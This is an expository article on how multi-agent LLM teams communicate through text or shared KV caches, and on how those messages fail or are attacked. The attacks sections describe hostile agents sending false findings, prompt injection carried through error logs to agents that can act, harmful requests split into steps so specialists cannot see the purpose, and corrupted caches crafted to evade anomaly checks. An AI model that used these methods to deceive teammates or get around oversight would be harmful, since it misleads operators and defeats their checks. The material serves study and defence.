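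### What a KV cache contains

A language model processes text in layers. Qwen3-8B, the open model in many of these experiments, has 36 of them. Every layer computes keys and values for each token, which are lists of numbers. The keys make it possible to find the token later, and the values hold what the layer has worked out about it in context. To write the next word, each layer computes a query, compares it with the keys of all the tokens so far, and averages their values, giving most weight to the best matches:

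$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $q$ is the query, $K$ and $V$ are the stored keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. The softmax function turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to 1. After the question "Which rack lost its fans?", the query might match the keys of the log line about rack 7, and the values from that line would then shape the answer. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

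The cache is much larger than the text. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cache for Qwen3-8B takes 144 kibibytes per token. A log of 50,000 tokens therefore produces a cache of about seven gigabytes, while the text takes a few hundred kilobytes.

Sending a cache can still save time, because a model reads all the tokens of a text at once but writes them one at a time. In a test with a very small model, *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 milliseconds for reading a 103-token prompt and 1,312 milliseconds for writing an 80-token message.

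### The relay, step by step

The simplest systems connect copies of one model. The best known is LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*. If the hardware agent in the payment case used such a relay to report to the orchestrator, it would work like this:

1. The hardware agent reads its instructions and its sensor log, which fills its cache.
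2. It can then reason without words. A model normally turns the output of its last layer into a token and reads that token as its next input. In LatentMAS, the output itself becomes the next input, after a fixed calculation that makes it resemble an ordinary one. The agent repeats this for up to 80 steps, and each step adds to the cache.
3. The software around the models copies the cache and places the keys and values of each layer before those in the same layer of the orchestrator's cache.
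4. The keys also encode each token's position in the text, so the software may have to renumber them. Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Primitives*, put the receiver's instructions first. If these take up 200 tokens, the sender's first token moves from position 1 to position 201.
5. The orchestrator reads its question and writes an answer. Its queries now search the hardware agent's keys as well as its own, as if it had read the log itself.

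Zou and colleagues prove that a copy of the same model produces the same output from the cache as from the sender's full sequence of inputs, because the cache holds exactly what the receiver would have computed. Sending a full cache is therefore equivalent to forwarding the entire log. The receiver doesn't have to process the log, but the log still takes up just as much of its context window.

Zou and colleagues also calculate that one step of wordless reasoning in Qwen3-8B can hold as much information as 377 tokens of text. They assume that each of the thousands of dimensions in a step can independently take one of three meanings. The figure is an upper limit on what a step could encode, and no experiment has measured how much of it a receiver can use. The news about the fans takes only about a dozen tokens, far below that limit.

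### The claimed gains

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine benchmarks with Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. In one design, a planner, a critic and a refiner passed their work along a chain to a solver. In the other, three specialists sent their work to a summariser. LatentMAS was on average 2.8% more accurate in the chain and 4.6% more accurate with the specialists than the same teams using text. It ran about four times as fast and used 71–84% fewer output tokens.

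The token figure makes the system look somewhat more efficient than it is, because the totals for the team of specialists count only the last agent's answer and leave out the other agents' wordless steps. Some of the accuracy gains are also small in absolute terms. On the AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, LatentMAS never beat the text team by more than about one problem. Every agent also saw the whole question, so none had a local finding to share.

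*KVComm* (Shi, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025) tests the sharing of local findings. The sender reads a document, and the receiver gets only the question. Both must be copies of one model or variants of the same base model. To reduce the amount of data, the sender passes on its key-value cache from only some layers, favouring those where the question's tokens attend most to the document and those near a chosen depth.

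The results depend heavily on how many layers the sender shares. One test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two documents, and scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answer. Two Llama models of 3 billion parameters scored 0.23 without communication and 0.43 with text messages. Sharing 30%, 50% and 70% of the layers gave 0.46, 0.57 and 0.65, while a receiver with the whole document scored 0.73. With two Qwen models, sharing 30% of the layers gave only 0.02, compared with 0.13 without communication. The paper's headline claim that 30% of the layers can be enough to match a receiver with the full text therefore does not hold for every pair.

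Text was also at a disadvantage in this comparison because the sender did not know the question and had to guess which parts of the document to mention, like the agent with the repair manual in Chu and Shen's lookup task. The cache contained the whole document, at least in the layers the sender shared.

Cache-to-Cache connects different models, whose caches differ in size and in what the numbers represent, so Fu and colleagues train a small network to translate between them. Both models read the same question. For each token, the network combines the sender's keys and values with the receiver's own and adds the result to the receiver's cache. Fu and colleagues report 3.1–5.4% higher accuracy than with text messages and 2.5 times the speed. In one example, the whole exchange took 445 milliseconds, including 90 for the translation, compared with 1,596 for text. As in LatentMAS, the receiver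 already had the full question, so any benefit had to come from the other model's knowledge or its different interpretation of the question.

### An audit that swapped the caches

These systems' accuracy gains do not show that the receiver uses what the sender found. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, an audit by Cheng, Das and Ramnath (August 2026), tested whether it does by keeping the receiver and its question the same but giving it a cache from another question. If the content of the message matters, this swap should lower accuracy.

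Cheng and colleagues first built a task that the receiver could not solve alone. The sender read a list of four invented facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver saw only a signal word and had to say which of four names it belonged to. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Each condition had three runs of 500 questions, and they counted answers in an unusable format as wrong.

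With LatentMAS and Qwen3-8B, the receiver clearly used the facts in the sender's cache. It answered all 1,500 questions correctly with the right cache, 23–25% with the cache of a similar list that didn't contain the answer, and only about 11% with the cache from another question. The last result is worse than guessing because in about 64% of cases the receiver gave the answer that would have been correct for the other question.

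The result held for other models. With the right cache, two more Qwen models and Microsoft's phi-4 answered almost every question correctly, and Mistral-Nemo-12B answered about 85% correctly. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the facts as short paragraphs, Qwen3-8B still answered every question correctly with the right cache and at most about 6% with any substitute.

They then made the same swap on standard benchmarks, where the receiver sees the whole question. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B over five runs of 500 questions.

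| Benchmark | Right cache | Another question's cache |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 75.2% | 74.8% |

Failing to find a difference may only mean that the experiment was too small, so Cheng and colleagues tested whether they could rule out any difference larger than 2.8 percentage points. They set this limit in advance, using the average gain over text that Zou and colleagues had reported for the chain. They ruled out a larger difference for all seven combinations of a Qwen model and a benchmark, although the right cache had a small advantage of 1.5 points in one of them. For Mistral-Nemo, they detected no advantage for the right cache but could not rule out a difference of 2.8 points.

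The receiver's answers depended on the cache's contents. When the cache held random numbers with the same average and spread as the real ones, Qwen3-8B got at most two of 500 questions right.

### Why a higher score is not proof

On MedQA, filling the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but substituting the cache from another patient's case lowered it by only 0.4 points. The 14.3-point gap reflects the difference between a well-formed cache and a meaningless one, whatever question the sender had been working on. An experimenter who tested only zeros might wrongly attribute all 14.7 points to the sender's findings.

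A comparison with a single agent has the same weakness. Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS with Qwen3-8B scored 93.8% on GSM8K and a single agent 81.1%. In the audit, the receiver reached 93.7% when given the cache from an unrelated problem. The two studies used different GSM8K problems, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, most of the lead over a single agent probably comes from something other than the earlier agents' work on the problem, such as differences in the prompts.

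Cheng and colleagues did not compare caches with text, so these results don't show that text would have been better. Their first task shows that a cache can carry facts perfectly. They argue that if the receiver can solve a benchmark without the cache, the results cannot show whether it used the cache. They cite another audit of LatentMAS, by Zhang and Emu, that reached the same general conclusion.

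### Why the three systems differed

Cheng and colleagues also tested KVComm and Cache-to-Cache on the task with invented facts. Qwen3-8B was the receiver in all three cases. The table shows averages over three runs.

| What the receiver got | LatentMAS | KVComm | Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts as text | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| The right cache | 100% | 31.6% | 23.0% |
| The cache of a list without the answer | 24.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
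| Another question's cache | 11.1% | 22.6% | 22.7% |
| Zeros | 1.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

KVComm conveyed a little information, and Cache-to-Cache conveyed none that the audit could detect. Their designs may explain why. LatentMAS gives the receiver every layer of a cache that its own model could have produced. KVComm sent only 11 of 36 layers, so the receiver had no access to the facts in the other 25. This was the setting that sends the least data, and KVComm's own tests suggest that sending more layers would have helped. Cache-to-Cache was trained to combine two models' versions of the same text, token by token, so a receiver that has never seen the facts has no matching tokens to combine with the sender's.

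Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in *See What I See, Know What I Think*. They had one copy of Qwen3-4B send its cache to another and deleted some of the cache's 288 parts (eight per layer). When the receiver could also read the problem, keeping 10 parts was enough for 88.3% accuracy on GSM8K, close to the 91.7% with the whole cache. When it could not, accuracy stayed low even with 150 parts. Cache-to-Cache also failed in their tests when only the sender saw the problem, with at most 3% correct on a set of harder mathematics problems.

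A system that discards most of a cache, or translates it poorly, can still score nearly as well on a test where the receiver has the question, but it may be useless for sharing local findings.

### Later systems with separate evidence

Some newer systems address this weakness. Chen and colleagues train a translator in two stages. It first learns to reproduce the cache the receiver would have computed from the same text, and then to help the receiver write correct answers, sometimes without access to the question. Receivers given only the translated cache solved 64–82% of the harder mathematics problems, depending on the pair of models, which they could not have done without information from the sender.

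In another test, two agents each read a different supporting document without seeing the question. A third agent then received the question, some irrelevant documents and the two translated caches. In one configuration, it gave the exact answer 56% of the time, compared with 24% for a receiver given the senders' complete documents as text and 36% for one given all the documents in a single prompt. The difference probably comes from training, since the caches cannot have contained more evidence than the documents they came from. Chen and colleagues trained the translator on this task, while the models that read text apparently had no such training.

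The same caution applies to XKV, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*. Its translator also learned from correct answers. Two models receive the same question and complementary halves of the evidence. XKV summarises both models' caches together, so the receiver's own cache can influence what it is sent. Across 45 combinations of models and datasets, XKV scored 52.4 on average, compared with 48.9 for text messages, and was 6.8 times as fast, though text did better on one of the five datasets.

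CacheBack, the system by Rossi and colleagues, needs no training and lets the receiver request what it needs. Three agents read different Wikipedia articles, at least 120,000 tokens in all, and a fourth answers a question about them, such as the heights of the highest points in the five largest US states. With Qwen3-8B, the three complete caches would have left the receiver too little room to write an answer, so it sends its question to the other agents instead. Each sender calculates which parts of its text match the question's words most strongly and passes on only the cache for those parts. CacheBack gives extra weight to passages that matter to only one word of the question, such as a machine name, because a simple average over the whole question would miss them.

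With Qwen3-8B, CacheBack raised accuracy on 50 questions from 40.7% to 55.3% and cut the median time to an answer from 612 seconds to 192. The agents using text also knew the question when they wrote their reports. When Rossi and colleagues had the senders select passages for an unrelated question about a small-business loan, accuracy fell from 46% to 23% at a setting that kept one sixteenth of the text. The value of the message therefore depended on the receiver's question.

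It is less clear whether the numerical format helped. CacheBack sends a list of numbers for each selected token, but Rossi and colleagues point out that a sender could replace most of these lists with the tokens' identifiers, in effect quoting the original text. Only the steps of wordless reasoning cannot be replaced this way. The text agents wrote reports in their own words, so a fairer comparison would use agents that copy the same passages into an ordinary message. Selecting the passages would take no longer, and people could read the message.

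### What a team gains and gives up

The time saved is the best-supported advantage, and it depends on how much of the work is writing messages. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) averages the caches of two Qwen models of different sizes that have read the same question. The receiver produced its first word 12 times faster than when it received a text message, but it finished its answer only about 1.5 times faster because it still had to write the answer. An agent that spends most of its time running tools would save even less.

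The evidence that caches preserve information better than text is more mixed. Jin and colleagues gave a model another agent's partial solution to a mathematics problem, with sentences from unrelated problems inserted. With ten such sentences, accuracy fell to 47% when the model received the solution as text, but only to 93% when it received a cache. However, their method assumes that reading a text and receiving its cache have practically the same effect, in which case the extra sentences should reduce accuracy by about the same amount in both forms. The difference may therefore come from how the experiment presented the two versions.

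Passing internal states requires compatible models. Copies of one model can exchange caches directly. Khare found that one Qwen model could sometimes use another's cache unaltered, but accuracy usually fell to about the level of guessing. Different models generally need a translator for each direction of each pair, so ten models could need 90 translators. *Beyond tokens* points out that the software also needs access to both models' internal states. Developers who reach a model only through a company's text interface lack this access, as do two companies that connect their agents through Agent2Agent.

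Sending a cache may also reveal more than the sender intends. If the data-centre company refuses to export its sensor readings, sending a full cache of them would come close to exporting them. Rossi and colleagues warn that their messages do not guarantee confidentiality, because they derive from the sender's private material.

Passing caches also leaves the team without a readable transcript. When agents send text and the orchestrator wrongly blames the new software, an engineer can read the messages to check whether the news about the fans arrived. A cache contains only numbers, so the same check requires an experiment like the one by Cheng and colleagues. Supervisors are also less able to notice tampering, because an altered cache looks much like any other.

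LatentMAS has a "debug mode" that partly makes up for this. Each agent produces its usual cache for the next agent and, from the same starting point, a text for the engineer. Zou and colleagues checked 100 mathematics problems by hand. The text was correct for 77 of the 80 problems that the team answered correctly, and wrong for 18 of the 20 that it answered incorrectly. In one failure, the text showed an agent adding the price of a toy car to the price of a doll, a mistake the solver then repeated.

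But the next agent never receives this text, which is a second attempt at the same problem by the same model. Two attempts will often succeed or fail together because the problem is easy or hard. The sentence about the doll was ambiguous, so the solver could have misread it independently. The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the text describes what the cache conveyed.

### Combining text and states

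*Beyond tokens* recommends text for anything that people need to check and internal states for intermediate exchanges between closely connected agents. Jin and colleagues use internal states more widely. They build systems from small groups of agents, such as a solver and a critic, and the agents exchange caches within and between groups. Each group has the same interface as an ordinary agent, so a developer can replace an agent in an existing team with a group.

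An agent could also write out the decisive findings and send the cache with them. The hardware agent could report "the fans in rack 7 stopped at 13:58" and pass on its reading of the log as a cache. The text would leave a record, but the receiver might rely on the cache instead.

Mixing the two does not automatically improve results. Zou and colleagues tried two mixtures with Qwen3-8B:

| How the agents reason and communicate | GSM8K | Programming (MBPP+) | MedQA |
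|---|---|---|---|
| Reason and communicate in text | 92.3% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Reason in text, send caches | 90.1% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Reason without words, send text | 85.5% | 66.4% | 65.9% |
| Reason without words, send caches | 93.8% | 74.6% | 75.3% |

Both mixtures did worse than the text-only team. The agents that reasoned without words could pass on only the last 128 tokens of their text, which probably explains part of their poor result. The agents that reasoned in text and sent caches had no such limit and still did worse, so replacing text messages with caches did not produce the gain on its own.

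None of these papers reports latent communication between agents in a commercial product. Liu, Zhang and colleagues write that deployed systems coordinate exclusively through natural language. Companies store and reuse KV caches to avoid processing the same text twice, but *Beyond tokens* treats this as separate from sending messages. A company that runs its own models could use latent communication internally without announcing it.

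## Experiments: wrong and malicious messages

An agent that receives a local finding usually can't check it, because it can't see the evidence itself. In the payment case, the network agent has no access to the fan sensors, so it must either trust the hardware agent's report or ignore it. Agents that readily believe one another will pool true findings well, but they will accept false ones just as readily.

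Suppose the hardware agent reports that the fans in rack 7 ran normally all day, which is false. This could happen in several ways:

- The agent made an honest error. It read the log correctly, but the sensor was stuck at its last reading.
- The agent is faulty and often misreads its logs.
- The agent is hostile, because someone who wants to hide the failure controls it.
- The agent mistook outside text for an instruction. An outsider can write text that looks like an order, and an honest agent may follow it and pass it on. This is called prompt injection.

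A team could detect a stuck sensor by comparing it with a second one, and a faulty agent by its record of past mistakes. A hostile agent is harder to catch because it can adapt to the team's checks. Verifying the sender's identity doesn't protect against prompt injection, because the compromised agent is a genuine member of the team.

### Planting a faulty agent

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested six existing multi-agent systems, built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, with one faulty agent in each. Without telling the other agents, the researchers either rewrote the faulty agent's role so that it would make subtle mistakes or altered its messages before they were delivered. Because the researchers introduced the errors themselves, the results are easier to interpret than the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 that Kim and colleagues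 reported for agents' own mistakes.

| Structure | How messages travel | Average fall in score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent works with agents that also talk to each other | 5.5 |
| Flat | Agents talk back and forth as equals | 10.5 |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 |

Performance fell most in programming, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for trick arithmetic questions and about 5 each for translation and for judging texts.

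Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchies, but they tested only two systems of each type, and the systems differed in other ways. In one of the hierarchical systems, two debaters answered the same question and a judge chose between them. Only one debater was faulty, so the judge always had an honest answer to choose. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the programmer, and no other agent wrote a competing version. One linear and one flat system were also tested only on the programming task, which may exaggerate the losses of those structures. A hierarchy is also vulnerable to faults in the agent that hands out the work. In both systems where Huang and colleagues made that agent faulty, it did more damage than a faulty programmer.

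They then tried two repairs, telling every agent to challenge what it received and adding an inspector that corrected messages on the way. In one linear system, a faulty programmer had cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two repairs together brought it back to 75.0. This works for programs because an inspector can find a bug by reading the code. An inspector that reads "the fans in rack 7 ran normally" can't tell whether it is true without the sensor log. Even with code, agents that had noticed a bug accepted the same code once a comment said the bug had been corrected.

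### Lost and incomplete messages

Messages can also go wrong even when no agent is faulty. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, made messages disappear, arrive late or lose part of their content in more than 29,000 runs. Their ranking of structures differs greatly from that of Huang and colleagues. Flat teams still completed 53.0% of tasks, while sequential teams completed 3.3% and hierarchical teams 3.2%.

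Nearly all of the flat teams' advantage came from one step, the handoff of evidence to the agent that verifies or decides. When that message was lost, flat teams succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the others, mainly because the evidence could still reach the deciding agent by another route. When instructions or tool results were lost earlier, success rates differed by less than one point. As in the study of a judge with two debaters, teams coped well when the deciding agent had a second source for what it needed. The labels "flat" and "hierarchical" don't reliably indicate whether it has one.

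About a fifth of the failures gave no immediate sign of a problem. When messages had lost part of their content, 76% of failures gave no such sign, because a report on two racks looks complete to a reader who doesn't know it should cover three. A sender could reduce this risk by stating how many findings its message contains.

### Messages that leave out the purpose

A team of agents can do something that no single agent would have agreed to, even when every message in the team is accurate. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied malicious users who ask a system of honest agents for something harmful. The table shows how often systems built on GPT-4o completed the harmful task.

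| Type of task | One agent | Orchestrator with specialists | Chain | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser (100 tasks) | 10.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Programming (160 tasks) | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Desktop computer (44 tasks) | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

In the browser tasks, the orchestrator split the request into single steps, such as filling in one field, and a specialist that received one step could not tell what it was for. The peers could all see the goal and refused more often. In the programming chain, the request probably looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. The desktop figures are based on very few cases (two successes for the single agent and seven for the chain).

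No team structure was safest in every setting, and the choice of model mattered at least as much as the structure. With GPT-5.4, systems completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the harmful programming tasks, however they divided the roles. Giving GPT-4o agents the team's full history had no consistent effect. In programming, it raised the share of harmful tasks completed from 17.5% to 23.8% in teams with an orchestrator but lowered it from 20.6% to 15.0% in teams of peers.

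### Instructions from outside

Prompt injection becomes more dangerous in a team because the agent that reads outside text is often not the one that can act on it. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, describes attacks in which outside text enters through one agent, passes through honest agents, and reaches one that is allowed to run code or send email. Each step can look valid because the first agent was allowed to read the text, its report seemed reasonable, and the last agent acted on a request from an agent it trusted.

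In the payment case, a customer might type a sentence into a form, and that sentence might end up in the error log. If the software agent then tells the orchestrator that "the log recommends restarting db-2", the orchestrator can't tell from that message that a customer wrote the recommendation. One defence is to keep outside text, and everything derived from it, labelled with its origin. Another is to check each action against the user's original request rather than the last message. Both depend on information that agents easily lose when they summarise or reword.

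Even after the attack is stopped, a false finding may remain in the shared store, in other agents' summaries and in decisions based on them, so the team needs a record of what each conclusion relied on. Such records are rare in research too. Of the 44 security evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined, 20 recorded complete runs, and only one of those 20 explicitly reported which events depended on which.

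The same review shows that researchers know little about the effect of communication itself. In 21 of the evaluations, comparing the team with a single agent would have shown whether the team made an attack worse, but only six made that comparison. The other 15 show that teams can fail, but not whether a single agent would have failed as often.

### A hostile specialist and its cache

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) tests what happens when agents send KV caches as well as text. An orchestrator can't read a suspicious cache the way it can read a text message. The experiment ran the small model Qwen3-4B on the 65 HiddenBench tasks. Each specialist held part of the evidence and sent the coordinator a short statement. In the cache version, it also sent its full cache, from which the coordinator worked out the answer. The experiment then made one specialist in each task hostile.

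| What the hostile specialist did | Correct with caches | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all honest) | 21–22 of 65 | 15 of 65 |
| Argued for a wrong answer | 15 | 21 |
| Put random numbers in part of its cache | 0 | 19 |
| Inflated the numbers in part of its cache | 0 | 20 |

The text figures in the last two rows come from roughly comparable attacks on the visible messages. The text team did better with a hostile member than without one, which is unlikely to be a real benefit, so differences of about six tasks are weak evidence of an effect. The model was also weak at the task, getting only 18 right with all the evidence in one prompt. The cache team's fall from 21 to 15 when a specialist lied could therefore be chance, although the team chose the liar's preferred answer in 27 of the 65 tasks.

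The evidence for the collapse to zero is much stronger. On 7,405 HotpotQA questions, random numbers in one specialist's cache cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 45% to zero. The larger Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 52% to about 36% with random numbers, but inflated numbers cut it to zero as well.

Brito and Baquero first tried to catch hostile specialists by having a verifier read their statements. When specialists argued for a wrong answer, the verifier rejected 33 of the 65 hostile ones and 89 of the 188 honest ones, which is hardly better than chance. Against corrupted caches, it raised the number of correct answers only from zero to 9 or 10 of 65, because the statements that came with the caches could still look plausible. Chu (2026) argues more generally in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a control on one layer of a system cannot detect an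 attack confined to another.

A check for unusually large numbers caught every random or inflated cache without rejecting an honest one. But when the attacker used full access to the coordinator's model to choose numbers of normal size, the check caught none of the 65 malicious caches, and only five answers were right.

### What a signature proves

Brito and Baquero had more success with a message authentication code. The sender computes a short code from the cache and a secret key, and the receiver's software recomputes it. If anyone without the key changes even one number in transit, the codes will not match. Their version also covers the sender's identity, the session and the visible statement, so nobody can pass off an old cache as a new one. It accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones, as expected from its design. But a hostile specialist has a valid key and can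 sign a false cache. Like a signature on text, the code shows only who sent the message and that it arrived unchanged.

Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, try to go further by hiding a faint pattern in the numbers of the cache. A secret key determines the pattern, and a checking program measures how strongly it is present. The program accepts any cache that scores above 0.01. Honest caches scored at least 0.291, and checks with a wrong key scored at most 0.007 in the main test. Beheshti and Xu report that the method detects all the alterations they tried, but their own figures contradict this:

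| Change to the cache | Pattern score | Correct answers on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Mild random noise in the values | 0.291 | 0.0% |
| Strong random noise in keys and values | 0.036 | 1.0% |
| Targeted change to keys and values | 0.302 | 1.4% |

All four scores are above 0.01, so the program would accept all four caches. Beheshti and Xu count it as detection that the pattern was still there. A stricter limit would catch the strong noise, but the targeted change scores about the same as an honest cache. Beheshti and Xu could also identify which layers an attacker had altered, but only by comparing them with clean copies, which a receiver wouldn't have. An ordinary authentication code would have rejected every altered cache.

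The pattern is more useful for detecting when an agent has discarded earlier agents' work. Later agents add to a cache without changing the earlier part, so the first agent's pattern should still be there at the end. It was present in all 500 normal runs, but in only 3 of the 500 runs where the second agent ignored its input. An authentication code on each separate handoff would miss the discarded work. However, Beheshti and Xu acknowledge that an agent can still pass the check if it keeps everything it received and adds something misleading under its own valid key.

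### Voting and unique findings

A team needs other evidence to tell whether a signed message is true. Suppose three agents each read a different sensor in rack 7, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. If one agent always lies, the vote is right only when both honest agents are, which happens 81% of the time. With five agents, one of them a liar, the vote is right 95% of the time.

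This kind of redundancy requires several agents with access to the same fact, and it fails if they share a source of error. Three agents that read the same stuck sensor will agree on the wrong answer. Copies of one model can also make the same error even when they read different sources, and *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof that voting can then lock in a wrong answer.

The team must also control who may vote. Classical results on faulty computers show that the honest members are guaranteed to be able to reach agreement if fewer than a third of all members are faulty, so a team of seven can tolerate at most two. An attacker who can add agents at will can exceed any such limit. Signatures help because they let the team count each known member once.

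Voting on the final answer works badly when only one agent holds the decisive finding. In the payment case, the software and network agents would outvote the hardware agent two to one. Larger teams can do even worse. Suppose one of five agents has the decisive finding and is right 95% of the time, while the shared evidence misleads the other four, who are each right 20% of the time. The majority is right if the informed agent and at least two others are right, or if the informed agent is wrong and at least three others are right:

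$$0.95 \times 0.181 + 0.05 \times 0.027 \approx 0.17$$

The vote is right 17% of the time, although one member alone would be right 95% of the time. With four more misled agents, the vote's accuracy falls to about 5%.

Giving more weight to the dissenter does not solve this, because a hostile agent can dissent too:

| | The fans stopped | The fans ran normally |
|---|---|---|
| Software agent votes for | New software | New software |
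| Network agent votes for | New software | New software |
| Hardware agent votes for | Cooling failure (honest) | Cooling failure (hostile) |
| Correct answer | Cooling failure | New software |

The votes are the same in both columns, so any rule that uses only the votes must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. Brito and Baquero make the same point about filters that reject unusual caches. An honest specialist may look unusual because it saw something the others did not.

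The team can avoid this by voting on facts instead of conclusions. For example, the agents that can see relevant evidence, such as a second temperature sensor or the thermometer inside db-2, could vote on whether the fans in rack 7 stopped at 13:58. Once the team has settled the fact, all the agents can reason from it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes something similar for agents that reason about the same question, which is to audit the points where their arguments diverge instead of counting their answers.

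Collecting findings before agents see each other's votes also helps. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that give in to a majority still represent their original premise internally, where other agents cannot see it. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), agents write down a private answer, a public answer and the document they want to share.

### Claims with sources

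Agents can check a reported fact only if the message includes its source. Given the message "The fans in rack 7 stopped at 13:58, according to sensor F7, log line 20,114", any agent with access to the log can look up the reading. One honest agent with access can expose a misread or invented reading without a vote. Checking the log does not help if the sensor was wrong, or if the data-centre company won't let anyone else see the log. Zhou and colleagues found the same limit in recovering damaged evidence. Recovery worked while the team had an unaffected route to the information, and failed when the same fault affected every route.

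Looking up evidence for every message would use many tokens, so a team may have to choose where to do it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) picked one agent based on measurements of how individual agents respond to errors, and gave it documents retrieved for the original question. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, and token use rose by 16%.

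Citing sources does not show what a sender has left out. Yang and colleagues describe research in which reports that were all true led a group to a false belief. A hostile hardware agent could report the minor warnings from racks 3 and 12, cite the right log lines and leave out rack 7. If the orchestrator asks for the state of the fans in every rack between 13:30 and 14:10, the agent must disclose rack 7's failure, leave a visible gap, or make a statement that the log contradicts.

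## Reports from systems in use

Companies that run teams of agents see problems that experimenters didn't think to test for, but they choose which ones to publish. One of the fullest accounts, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), describes the feature that lets Claude, Anthropic's model, search the web and a user's documents to answer complex questions.

### Anthropic's research system

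A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window, because the software cuts the conversation off at 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, typically three to five at once, and sends each a brief with an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. The subagents search separately and return condensed findings. The lead agent combines these and decides whether it needs another round. Finally, a citation agent searches the documents for the passage behind each claim in the report.

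Early briefs were much shorter. When the lead agent asked only for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Other early teams started 50 subagents for a simple query, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, or distracted one another with too many updates. Unlike the ideal agents in the theory, these agents evidently could not ignore messages they didn't need. Anthropic responded with more detailed briefs and rules for how much effort each kind of query should get. A simple factual query now gets one agent and 3–10 tool calls, a comparison gets 2–4 subagents, and complex research may get more than ten.

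For long results, Anthropic recommends that a subagent save its full output to a file and send the lead agent only a short reference, so that no information is lost when agents restate the results. In the payment case, the hardware agent could save its complete list of fan events and report "minor warnings from three racks, details in this file". The lead agent could open the file once it learned that db-2 is in rack 7.

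In the 2025 design, the lead agent had to wait for each set of subagents to finish. It couldn't redirect them while they worked, and they couldn't coordinate with each other, so the network agent's discovery about rack 7 would have reached the hardware agent only in the next round, as part of a new brief.

### What the 90% figure shows

On an internal Anthropic test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic doesn't report the number of questions or the scores, so this could be a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. The subagents used the smaller model, so better models don't explain the gain.

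Agent teams might outperform single agents because they use more computation. Anthropic's teams use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and its single agents about 4 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. In Anthropic's analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens.

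The studies that tried to equalise budgets support the same conclusion. Tran and Kiela's single agents did at least as well as teams once they had 1,000 thinking tokens, and in the scaling study by Kim and colleagues, an orchestrated team did no better than one agent on a variant of BrowseComp. However, these studies used questions that require a chain of linked facts. Anthropic's best example, naming all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, is much easier to divide. The single agent failed with slow, sequential searches, while the team split up the work and succeeded.

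On a task like this, a team can also make good use of more tokens than one agent can, because the searches would fill a single agent's context window. A fair comparison would give a single agent the same total number of tokens and let it start with an empty context window for each company, keeping notes in a file. Anthropic doesn't report such a test. The task also needs very little communication, since no subagent has to know what another has found. The 90.2% figure is therefore reasonable evidence for dividing up a broad search, but it provides little evidence about the value of exchanging findings.

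### Coding teams

Coding agents are harder to keep apart than search agents, because they change the same files. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, tried to have hundreds of agents build a web browser. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reported the first results in January 2026, and Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, later described the designs that Cursor had tried and dropped:

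| Design | How agents shared information | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | One shared file listed who was doing what, and an agent had to lock it before writing | Twenty agents worked at the speed of one to three, forgot to release locks and avoided hard tasks |
| Planner, executor, workers and judge | The planner wrote a complete plan in advance | The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan couldn't adapt to new problems |
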